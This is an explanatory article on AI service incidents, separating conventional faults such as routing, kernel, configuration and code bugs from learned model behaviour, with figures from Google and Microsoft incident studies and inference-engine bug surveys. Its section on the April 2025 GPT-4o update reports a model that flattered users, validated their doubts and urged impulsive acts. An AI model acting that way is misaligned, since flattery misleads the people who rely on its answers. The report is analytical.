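# Conventional software faults, configuration errors and integration bugs behind AI incidents

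## What counts as a conventional fault in an AI system

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software around it. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training on text. The software takes in the user's question, prepares it for the model, runs the calculation and displays the answer. When the product misbehaves, the model may have picked up something undesirable in training, or the weights may be fine and a programmer may have mistyped a setting or a chip may have added two numbers wrongly.

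A conventional fault is an error in code, configuration, data handling, hardware or deployment that engineers can describe and fix without reference to what the model learned. Learned behaviour is what a model does because of its trained weights when everything around it works as specified. Engineers have decades of practice catching conventional faults with tests, code review and cautious releases. Correcting learned behaviour usually requires different training, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

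### From a question to an answer

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise last week's correspondence with a client. The serving stack is engineers' term for all the software and hardware between that request and the answer. The request passes through the stack's layers in roughly the order below, and something can go wrong at each layer without any change to the model's weights.

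The first kind of conventional fault is in routing. Large services run several models on many machines, and a router chooses which model and machine handle each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, an "autoswitcher" chose a model for each question. It broke for part of a day, and chief executive Sam Altman said that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). A user who gets a weak answer cannot tell that the router is at fault.

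Next, the software adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the user's text. A careless sentence in the system prompt affects every conversation. Assistants that write code or carry out long tasks also have a harness, a program around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. Some of Anthropic's 2026 changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, introduced faults in the system prompt and harness.

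Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, summarises emails that a retrieval component fetches. It has rules to keep it away from messages with a confidential label, but in January 2026 customers reported that the rules were not working. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The model had only summarised the emails that the software supplied. Microsoft said that it had released a fix and that nobody had gained unauthorised access, according to Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*.

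The software must now combine a system prompt, some emails and a question into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chat template is the rule for arranging them in the exact format used in the model's training, with special markers where each speaker starts and stops. If the marker at the end of the user's turn is missing, a model may continue the question instead of answering it. A program called the tokenizer converts each token to a number. If an engineer mistakenly loads the tokenizer of a different model version, the same numbers may stand for different text, and the model receives nonsense in a valid format.

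The inference engine is the program that runs the trained model to produce output. For each position in the answer, it computes a probability for every possible token and draws one. Operators tune this code heavily for speed. Many also use quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time, and a bad choice of precision can change the answers. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to reply with incoherent text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to a bug introduced by an optimisation, in which inference kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations.

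Many services then filter the text before the user sees it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer in late 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson explained that one of the company's tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Some bugs in AI products could also occur in an online shop. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Bug Let People See Other Users’ Chat History Titles* reported one in March 2023, when ChatGPT's sidebar showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI's explanation, relayed by CPO Magazine, involved Redis, a widely used system for keeping recently used data quickly accessible. The bug may also have exposed the names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in one nine-hour window.

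Some of these faults are obvious. Others are silent failures, which produce wrong output without a crash or an error message. Ordinary programs often have a test oracle, a way of deciding whether the output is correct. For example, a tax program's total can be checked against the correct sum. Open questions to a chatbot seldom have such a clear test, so a fault in the router or the template can be mistaken for a weak model.

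### From data to weights

The software that prepares data and trains a model can break without any change in what the developers want the model to learn. A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. If a script for cleaning that text dropped every line containing a less-than sign, much of the computer code would be lost, and the model would be worse at programming even though nobody planned that.

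OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT, which begin with fine-tuning on examples of ideal responses. A bug here might pair answers with the wrong questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, other software rates them, and an update shifts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating is the reward, the number the model is trained to increase. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. A stray minus sign is enough to make training favour the worst answers, which once happened at OpenAI.

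Training updates a model's weights through arithmetic on many chips, and a defective chip can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that the hardware does not report. Even if the finished weights are exactly what the developers wanted, the model can fail when it is put into use. One cause is training–serving skew, a difference between how software computes a model's inputs in training and how it computes them in use. For example, a fraud detector has this problem if it learned from amounts in dollars but now receives them in cents.

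### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault for dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the ChatGPT incident of February 2024, the fault was the defective kernel code, the errors were wrong numbers inside the machine, and the failure was the nonsense on users' screens.

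A fault is dormant until something activates it. OpenAI's kernels went wrong only in certain GPU configurations, so a request that landed elsewhere would have come back in good English. An error can also vanish harmlessly, for example when a program overwrites a wrong value before using it. And the failure of one component acts as a fault in the next. On 19 February 2025 a misconfigured internal experiment at OpenAI set off a surge of traffic, the surge saturated the computers that run the models, and many users received blank responses, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025). (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Wrong output without a warning is, in their terms, an "unsignaled" failure.)

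The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues is broader than the everyday idea of a bug. They judge failure by what a system is for, so a service can meet its written specification and still fail. In that case, the fault is in the specification. They also count as faults some deliberate decisions made without malice, often as trade-offs. People frequently recognise these as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

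### Trigger and root cause

A fault can lie dormant for a long time, so engineers who write a postmortem (an account of an incident, its causes and the changes that followed) try to distinguish the trigger from the root cause. The trigger is the event that set off the incident, and the root cause is the underlying defect that made it possible.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an incident that shows the difference between a trigger and a root cause. Google was retiring a rack of machines, and its automation wiped the disks and then failed at a later step. Engineers ran the process again. The list of machines to wipe was now empty because the first run had already wiped the rack, and the program treated an empty list as "no filter" rather than "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. The retry was the trigger, but the root cause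 was the handling of empty lists, and any other empty list could have done the same damage. Users noticed only a slight delay, because Google's main data centres took over the traffic. A similar incident three years later had a much smaller blast radius (the share of users or machines that one faulty change can reach) because of repairs made after the first.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, tabulates triggers and root causes separately. The most common trigger is the release of a new program version (37%), and the most common root cause is software (41%).

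Undoing the change that triggered an incident can leave its root cause in place. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving essential user data, and some users of ChatGPT and other products got errors. Engineers rolled the system back to its previous working version, and service recovered after about 50 minutes. An hour and a half later, an automated deployment applied the same configuration again because a separate bug had kept the block on it from working (OpenAI, 2026).

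### A working test

Two questions are enough to classify most failures. The first is whether the failure would still have happened with the same weights if everything around them had worked as specified. If not, a conventional fault in the serving stack caused it. If so, the second question is whether it would still have happened if code and hardware had faithfully carried out the training plan, meaning the data, rewards and procedure that the developers intended. If not, a conventional fault in training caused it. If so, the failure is learned behaviour.

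The gibberish ChatGPT produced in February 2024 is easy to classify as a conventional fault, because the same weights would have produced ordinary sentences with correct kernels. ChatGPT was writing normally again within eight hours of OpenAI's first public notice. The evidence is only a few sentences from OpenAI, but they describe a specific mechanism, and no other explanation is better supported.

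By contrast, training caused a fault in OpenAI's models, which from late 2025 began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had trained its models to support a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for that style tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned one of the creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

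The Nerdy system prompt, which called for playful language, does not by itself explain the goblins. They also became more frequent in training samples without that prompt, at nearly the same relative rate, and increased again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy option. Running the same weights on flawless software would still produce goblins, and so would repeating the same training plan, because the reward worked as built and its designers had not foreseen what it would favour. OpenAI contrasts the episode with "model bugs", which show up in a falling test score or a spiking training metric and can be traced to a specific change.

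The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is harder to classify. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

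OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the sycophantic version from being released. Its results on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because the users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday they started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

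Under the test, GPT-4o's sycophancy is learned behaviour. Nobody has reported a fault in the serving stack or the training code, and the new reward was a deliberate choice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is a misjudgement about goals. The system-prompt edit does not make the sycophancy a configuration fault, because operators often patch learned behaviour from outside the model. OpenAI later did so in Codex, its coding tool, with an instruction against mentioning goblins.

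Yet much of the episode resembles an ordinary outage. A particular release triggered it, the checks had a fixable gap, and a rollback ended it. The software developer Simon Willison praised OpenAI's account by comparing it to a good outage postmortem, but for a "personality bug" (Willison, 2025). The choice of rewards would also count as a fault for Avižienis and colleagues, since it fits their class of bad decisions that people recognise only afterwards. The most accurate description is probably a learned behaviour that got through a weak release process. An incident count that allows only one label per event will leave out either the behaviour or the process.

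### Bugs that end up in the weights

A bug in training code is hard to classify because training writes its effects into the model's weights. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the ratings of good and bad answers. This is a conventional mistake, and a colleague could point to the line. But the resulting failure would persist even if the trained weights ran on perfect software, just as learned behaviour would. It would not have arisen if the intended training plan had been run with correct code. In dependability terms, the fault is in the code and the error is in the weights, where it remains after the code is corrected. The repair is therefore unconventional, since someone has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. It still makes sense to classify such a case by its origin, as a conventional fault.

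Identifying a conventional fault depends on knowing what the plan was, apart from the code. A payroll program can be checked against contracts and tax law, but a reward may have no full description other than the program that computes it. In the GPT-4o case, if the plan was just to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards, training carried it out. If the plan was to do so while keeping flattery in check, the weighting of the rewards could be called a configuration error. Learned behaviour still seems the better label, because there is no sign that the software applied weightings other than those OpenAI chose, but the argument for a configuration error has some merit. Avižienis and colleagues accept that even failures can be "subjective and disputable".

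A badly worded system prompt is a conventional fault even if the software delivers it exactly as the operator wrote it. This is because "as specified" has to cover what the service is for, and the operator can correct the wording without changing the model's weights.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which part of an AI system failed, because they see only the resulting behaviour. In August 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering some users in gibberish. One user who asked for a PDF got a string of words about planets and cheese, according to McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*. ChatGPT showed the same symptom in February 2024, but a faulty kernel and a damaged set of weights could both produce it. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that xAI acknowledged a temporary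 bug, since resolved, but gives no cause. The entry classes the event as an AI incident because an AI system malfunctioned and users suffered confusion and disruption, which would be true whichever part had failed.

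## What operators' incident records show about causes

Companies that run AI services know much more about their failures than outsiders do. They have the logs, they know which change went out shortly before a failure, and their engineers usually record a cause when they close an incident. Several teams have sorted these records by cause, and each found that conventional faults accounted for most of the incidents. How well these results reflect the risks of AI depends on which failures get recorded.

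### One machine learning pipeline at Google

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning (ML) pipelines, a chain of programs that repeatedly collects data, trains a model on it and puts the new version into use. They classified each outage by whether it was an ML problem and, separately, by whether it was a problem of distributed systems, in which many machines coordinate over a network. Most of the outages did not centre on ML and had more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system.

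In a later Google talk, *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon reports that 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". An outage can belong to both groups or to neither. For example, a training run whose machines get out of sync and overwrite each other's updates might belong to both, and an expired password on a single machine to neither. The share in neither group is between 30%, if the groups did not overlap, and 60%, if every ML outage was also a distributed one. Those outages could have happened in almost any software. McGlohon's examples of what usually goes wrong are badly validated releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

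The 30% is probably too high an estimate of learned behaviour. Training–serving skew occurs only in ML systems, but engineers can fix it in ordinary code, so it is a conventional fault. Some of the remaining 70%, however, may not be software faults. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) illustrates this with an invented outage at an online yarn shop. Revenue drops and customers complain about strange recommendations, yet the model and the serving stack are fine. Warm weather has shifted demand to light yarn, and the shop's best supplier has almost none left. The support and finance teams notice the problem before any automatic alarm goes off. Underwood says this is common in practice because the quality of a model's output is hard to monitor, and that many ML incidents are first discovered in public.

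### Severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's GPT models for business customers and keeps a database of incidents in its cloud services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used records from June 2020, just after the release of GPT-3, to February 2024. They selected incidents that engineers had already dealt with and that either belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. They used these hundreds of thousands of incidents to work out how Microsoft detected the problems and how long the problems lasted. For comparison, they collected the same number of incidents from other cloud services.

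The figures on causes come from a much smaller sample, limited to high-severity incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis and were not false alarms. Chen and colleagues could not publish the number of incidents because of company policy, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

Two of the researchers labelled these incidents by hand, because the records are a jumble of engineers' discussions, images and links. They split the sample at random. On the first 40% they worked independently, inventing categories as they went, and then settled their disagreements in meetings with the others. They used the next 20% to check whether they needed more categories. On the last 40% they measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

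κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two people chose the same label, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.921 for symptoms, 0.930 for root causes and 0.893 for fixes. These are very high, but they somewhat overstate how reliable the labelling was, because Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure several times and kept the round with the best agreement. A high kappa also doesn't rule out a missing category, since two people can agree perfectly on a label that fits badly.

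| Root cause | Share of severe incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Failing hardware and other maintenance problems (17.8%), network (4.7%), storage (4.7%) |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings (13.1%), conflicts after an update (6.4%), missing or too rigid settings (5.0%) |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Missing checks on data (6.7%), poor handling of errors (6.3%), bugs across several systems (6.3%), content filters (2.2%) |
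| Customers' usage | 14.1% | Queries that overload the service, for example |
| Operator error | 12.7% | Expired credentials and outdated software dependencies, for example |

(Chen and colleagues once give 22.5% for code bugs, but the categories add up to 100% only with 21.5%.)

Many of the cases are mundane. During maintenance, engineers configured far fewer copies of a model than the service needed, which degraded performance. An upload tool accepted a badly formatted dataset from a customer and passed it to the fine-tuning system, which failed. In another case, code ignored an error during a deployment and left an invalid model answering requests. Faulty graphics chips caused gibberish output, as OpenAI's defective kernels did in February 2024.

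About half of the severe incidents (49.8%) showed up as slow or failing service, and another 35.7% as failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service responded without an error, but the output was invalid. Most of these were poor answers (10.7% of all incidents), and the rest were content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text (3.8%). The same symptom could have several causes, so engineers could not identify the cause from the symptom alone.

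In the broader set, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for the AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. One reason monitors miss AI incidents is that a typical monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, and a fluent but wrong answer counts as a successful call. But 45.9% of the AI services were also still in development or preview, and they had a much narrower range of monitors. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of being AI from the effect of being new, and some of the gap should close as the services mature.

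Generative AI incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 in other services (Microsoft does not disclose the unit). That is about 1.7 times as long, although Chen and colleagues also give the ratio as 1.83. Incidents that people reported took longer than those that monitors caught, partly because automatic alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide. Ad hoc fixes ended only 22.4% of generative AI incidents, compared with 54.7% in other services. Another 19.7% of generative AI incidents cleared up without intervention. Engineers ended 15.2% with a rollback, 13.0% by changing the configuration and 12.1% by repairing or adding infrastructure, while customers or partners resolved 10.0%.

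Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of fixes. The second figure counts only the action that ended each incident, and engineers with a broken service usually prefer a quick rollback to writing and testing a patch. They can repair the code later, but that repair no longer counts as mitigation, so the low figure does not mean that Microsoft left most of the bugs in place.

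### A newer count with different categories

Microsoft researchers later counted incidents again and got quite different results. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a large platform that serves language models and other AI models. It attributes 60% to the inference engine, 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. The most common engine failure was timeouts, followed by running out of resources such as memory.

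Inference engines may not have become the main problem between the two studies, since Chen and colleagues had no category for them and the boundaries between the other categories also changed. For instance, the newer study's rules put a misconfigured deployment template under infrastructure. Adding these cases (about eight) to the 25 under model configuration brings configuration to 21% of incidents, fairly close to the 24.5% in the earlier study. "Timeout" is also closer to a symptom than a cause, because it doesn't explain why the engine was too slow.

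Incidents with several causes are also hard to classify. Chen and colleagues chose the category most prominent in the engineers' discussion, while the newer study uses the cause that comes first in the incident summary. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, give an example from the same 156 incidents. They classify an engine running out of resources as an infrastructure failure if a faulty machine caused it, and as an engine failure if the machines were healthy but the load was too high. These rules are reasonable, and five engineers applied them consistently (the kappa was 0.89 on a recheck of 31 incidents). But a faulty machine and an engine that cannot handle losing one may both have been necessary for the outage, and only one of them is counted.

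Monitors caught 74% of the 156 incidents before a customer complained. That is better than the 61.7% in the earlier study, though the newer sample contains only severe incidents on one platform. Recovery remained mostly manual. In May 2025 the median incident lasted about seven hours, but a quarter took 49 hours or more. Some remedies were ordinary engineering. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February to 0.01% in May after engineers changed how the platform kept long-running connections alive, which required no retraining. That customer is a selected example, however, and there was no control group.

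Most of these failures were easy to detect automatically. In 74% of the incidents, the platform returned HTTP 500, a general code for a server error. Only about five incidents involved invalid output, and Ranganathan and colleagues attributed all of them to misconfiguration. In one case they describe, speech models under heavy load produced malformed sequences, and the next program in the chain failed because it could not read them, though it would have accepted a wrong answer in the correct format.

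### How ordinary software compares

AI services seem to fail for many of the same reasons as other large online services. In Google's postmortem tables, new program versions triggered 37% of outages and configuration releases another 31%, so deliberate changes triggered more than two thirds. Hardware triggered only 2%. Software was the most common root cause, followed by failures in the development process (20%), complex system behaviour (17%) and deployment planning (7%).

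Google's 2% for hardware can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 27.2% for infrastructure, because Google's figure covers triggers and Microsoft's covers root causes, in a category that also includes networks and storage. AI hardware may still be somewhat less reliable than other hardware, given how heavily AI services use graphics chips, and a later section looks at the evidence on faulty chips. Chen and colleagues did not classify triggers, but engineers ended 15.2% of severe AI incidents by undoing a change, which suggests that changes triggered at least that share. The true share is probably higher, because a rollback is not always possible or the quickest option.

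*Understanding IT System Failures* (Rutkowski, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a larger but weaker source. It began with 7,804 incident reports that companies published between 2014 and 2022. A language model assigned each report a cause, but it marked most as unknown or scheduled maintenance, so the results rest on 2,323 reports. The model attributed 32.3% of these to misconfigurations or failed deployments, 30.0% to failures of an outside service, 16.1% to capacity problems, 10.8% to infrastructure and 8.0% to software bugs.

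The model's labels matched Rutkowski's own in 92% of the 151 reports he checked. It did worse on infrastructure failures and software bugs, which it often confused with other technical faults. Because one student was the only human labeller, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the thesis is decent evidence that configuration and deployment problems are among the most common causes. The categories also depend on what companies are willing to write. Human or process error accounts for 0.9% of the public reports, compared with 12.7% for operator error in Microsoft's internal records. The definitions differ, but Rutkowski suspects that companies are reluctant to blame their own people in public, which seems plausible.

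Configuration ranks high in all of these records, whether as a trigger or a root cause. This is one of the better-supported findings about AI services because it holds across companies and labelling schemes. The ranking of code bugs is much less stable, with shares ranging from 8% in the thesis to 21.5% at Microsoft. Google's 41% for "software" may include problems that others would classify differently.

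### Outages on public status pages

Outside researchers can also study AI outages, but they rarely learn the causes. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected more than 500 incident reports from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, posted up to August 2024. Only 6.15% of the reports came with a postmortem. General cloud providers disclose little more about causes. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, gathered 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but extracted root causes only from the 127 about Microsoft's Azure.

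Status pages are more useful for measuring how often services fail and for how long. The median incident lasted 1.32 hours for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and the median gap between incidents was about two days for both. OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, and they and Character.AI all had most of their incidents between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Heavy use could explain these patterns, and so could engineers releasing changes during office hours. Character.AI, which people use mainly for entertainment, did not have the same weekday pattern. Its engineers presumably also work on weekdays, which suggests heavy use is the cause, but its 36 reports are too few to be sure.

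In these reports, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services in the study. Chu and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's services were poorly isolated from each other, so one fault could take them all down.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested that customers could use one provider as a backup for another. In their data, however, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of days overall. Seven days is a small number, and the shared weekday pattern may account for part of the difference, but customers can't safely assume that the risks are independent. In September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages on the same day, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).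 A shared supplier could cause this, or users of a failed service could overload the next one by switching to it.

More recent figures come from Downdetector, a site run by the internet measurement company Ookla where people report that a service is not working. Ookla counts a "high-signal disruption day" when a service gets more than ten times its median number of reports. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 across four AI apps, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. An increase this large probably reflects a real decline in reliability, at least for Claude, but growth in users can inflate the figure. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily by the end, even if it failed no more often.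 IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes the disruptions to rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and complex agent workflows, but user complaints cannot establish any of these causes.

### What the counts leave out

The Microsoft study by Chen and colleagues has no root-cause category for learned behaviour. They mention hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, as an example of invalid output, but they classify every incident under infrastructure, configuration, code, customers' usage or operator error. Some learned behaviour may have been counted as customers' usage, because when a model returned unexpected content, engineers sometimes advised the customer to reword the prompt or switch to a more stable model. The study therefore does not rule out learned behaviour as a cause of some incidents.

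This gap is too small to overturn the result for the incidents in the sample. Infrastructure, configuration, code and operator error account for 85.9% of the severe incidents. Even if every incident with invalid output was caused by learned behaviour and had been filed under one of those four causes, conventional faults would still account for 71.4%. The true figure is likely to be higher, because broken chips and faulty filters also produce invalid output.

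The way incidents are selected for the sample is a bigger problem. The database exists to keep a cloud service running, and high severity there means serious disruption for many customers. A failed data centre easily qualifies, but a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a few people probably does not. Requiring a detailed root-cause analysis also excludes incidents that nobody managed to explain. Odd model behaviour may well be overrepresented among those.

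Many harms never lead to a service ticket. GPT-4o's sycophantic answers in April 2025 arrived promptly and without error messages, so an ordinary monitor would have counted them as successes. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad advice may not realise it was bad, or may realise but not tell the operator.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let C be the number of harmful events from conventional faults and L the number from learned behaviour, and let r_C and r_L be the probabilities that an event of each kind gets into the records. Then the share of recorded events that come from conventional faults is

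C·r_C / (C·r_C + L·r_L)

Suppose conventional faults and other causes produce equal numbers of incidents, but operators record 90% of the first kind and only 10% of the second. Conventional faults would then account for 90% of the records but only half of the incidents. These recording rates are hypothetical, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Without such estimates, a figure such as Microsoft's 85.9% does not show what share of AI risk comes from conventional faults.

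Giving every incident equal weight also distorts the counts. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) classifies a short interruption as an AI incident, while noting that there were no reports of injuries or violations of rights. In a simple tally, it would count as much as an incident in which someone died. Past counts are also little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters that have not happened yet, which are a large part of what worries people about advanced AI.

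Conventional faults are also missing from the records, especially when they are silent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in a single AI agent system over less than eight weeks. In each one, the system was failing for a period while all automatic indicators stayed green. The study included only incidents of this kind, so it doesn't show how common they are, but 22 is a lot for one system in that time. Its postmortems list both the trigger and a "concealer", meaning whatever was missing that would have let someone notice sooner. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in software that uses several model providers, argues that detectability almost entirely determines a failure's severity. That is too strong as a general rule, since an obvious outage at a hospital can be very serious, but a fault that nobody notices has more time to do damage and is less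 likely to appear in an operator's statistics.

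## What collections of bug reports show about AI software

In their incident records, operators usually name a broad cause, such as a code bug, and keep the code private. Open-source projects publish much more. For example, vLLM, a popular inference engine, has a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can read users' complaints there, as well as the developers' discussions and the lines they changed to fix each problem. Since 2025, several research teams have each collected hundreds of such bugs.

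The researchers behind these studies use similar methods. They download either the fixes or the closed reports that developers labelled as bugs, discard whatever is not really a bug, and read the rest. Typically, two people label symptoms and causes by hand and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, as in the first Microsoft study. For *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spent more than 500 hours labelling 929 bugs this way, with a kappa of 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for causes.

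### Bugs in inference engines

Liu and colleagues chose five engines. llama.cpp and MLC-LLM run on many kinds of device, including personal computers and phones. vLLM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed are meant for cloud servers, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM is meant for both cloud and smaller local servers. The researchers found 28 types of root cause and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Causes | Share | Most common types |
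|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 432 | 41% | Incorrectly programmed algorithms (184), misused programming interfaces (75) |
| Environment | 301 | 29% | Incompatible hardware or platform (138), incompatible versions (98) |
| Configuration | 242 | 23% | Wrong settings (105), unsupported models (65) |
| Input and output | 41 | 4% | Wrong conversion of text to tokens (12) |
| Resources | 37 | 4% | Wrong allocation of memory and other resources (14) |

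(Some bugs have several causes, so the numbers add up to 1,053, and the shares refer to that total.)

Many of the bugs are familiar programming mistakes. vLLM returned unexpected text because of an error in calculating each token's position in the sequence. In llama.cpp, simultaneous requests interfered with one another because they shared a variable that should have been separate for each request.

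Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms. The engine gave unexpected output in 122 cases (13%) and stopped responding without crashing in 35 (4%). The rest were features that did not work (11%), abnormal performance (6%) and what Liu and colleagues call silent errors (1%), such as a conversion tool that writes a damaged model file without a warning. Many of the 122 cases of unexpected output would also count as silent failures in a broader sense, so the total share of silent failures is higher than 1%.

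Crashes make up a smaller share of bugs once an engine is in use. Of the 603 crashes, 240 happened while installing the engine or converting a model to its format. Of the 664 bugs that appeared later, when engines were starting up or answering requests, 55% were crashes and 18% were unexpected output.

### Why existing tests missed most bugs

In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 in vLLM and in Transformers, a library of standard model implementations from the company Hugging Face. The leading cause was misuse of an application programming interface (API), the set of functions through which one piece of software uses another. For instance, a programmer might pass a function the wrong value or leave out a check that has to come first. API misuse accounted for 32% of the bugs in Transformers and 48% in vLLM, or 36% overall. Incorrectly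 programmed algorithms came second, with 30% and 33% respectively.

Jiang and colleagues report that in older studies of general deep learning frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, algorithm errors ranked first among causes and API misuse fifth. They suggest that the order has changed because libraries for language models add and alter functions quickly. That is plausible, but the ranking also depends on how each team categorizes bugs. Liu and colleagues attributed 7% of causes to API misuse, although their sample also included vLLM. They attributed 23% to configuration, which Jiang and colleagues blamed for 3 of their 313 bugs. The two teams probably labeled similar mistakes differently.

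The same caution applies to symptoms. Of the fixes, 38% concerned incorrect results or behaviour without a crash, compared with 13% for unexpected output in the engine study. The engine figure rises to 33%, closing most of the gap, if failed features and silent errors count as incorrect behaviour and installation and conversion bugs are excluded.

Both libraries have large collections of automated tests, but these rarely caught the bugs in the sample. In Transformers, a test failed at the time a programmer introduced the bug in only 14 of 230 cases (6%). Jiang and colleagues examined 139 of the bugs in detail to find out why:

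- In 32% of cases, no test ever ran the faulty function.
- In 42%, tests ran the function but not in a way that would set off the bug. One function could reuse earlier calculations, for example, and the tests covered it only with that option switched off.
- In 26%, tests ran all the faulty code and still passed because they did not check the right thing. One test confirmed that a table of numbers had the right dimensions after resizing, but not that it had kept the scaling the model needed.

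Developers normally run tests before they accept a change, and the sample would not include bugs they remove at that point, because those never need a later fix. The 6% is therefore not the share of all bugs that tests catch. But about three quarters of the bugs that escaped were in code that the tests either never ran or ran with too few variations, so more testing of the ordinary kind could have caught many of them.

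### Training frameworks and agents

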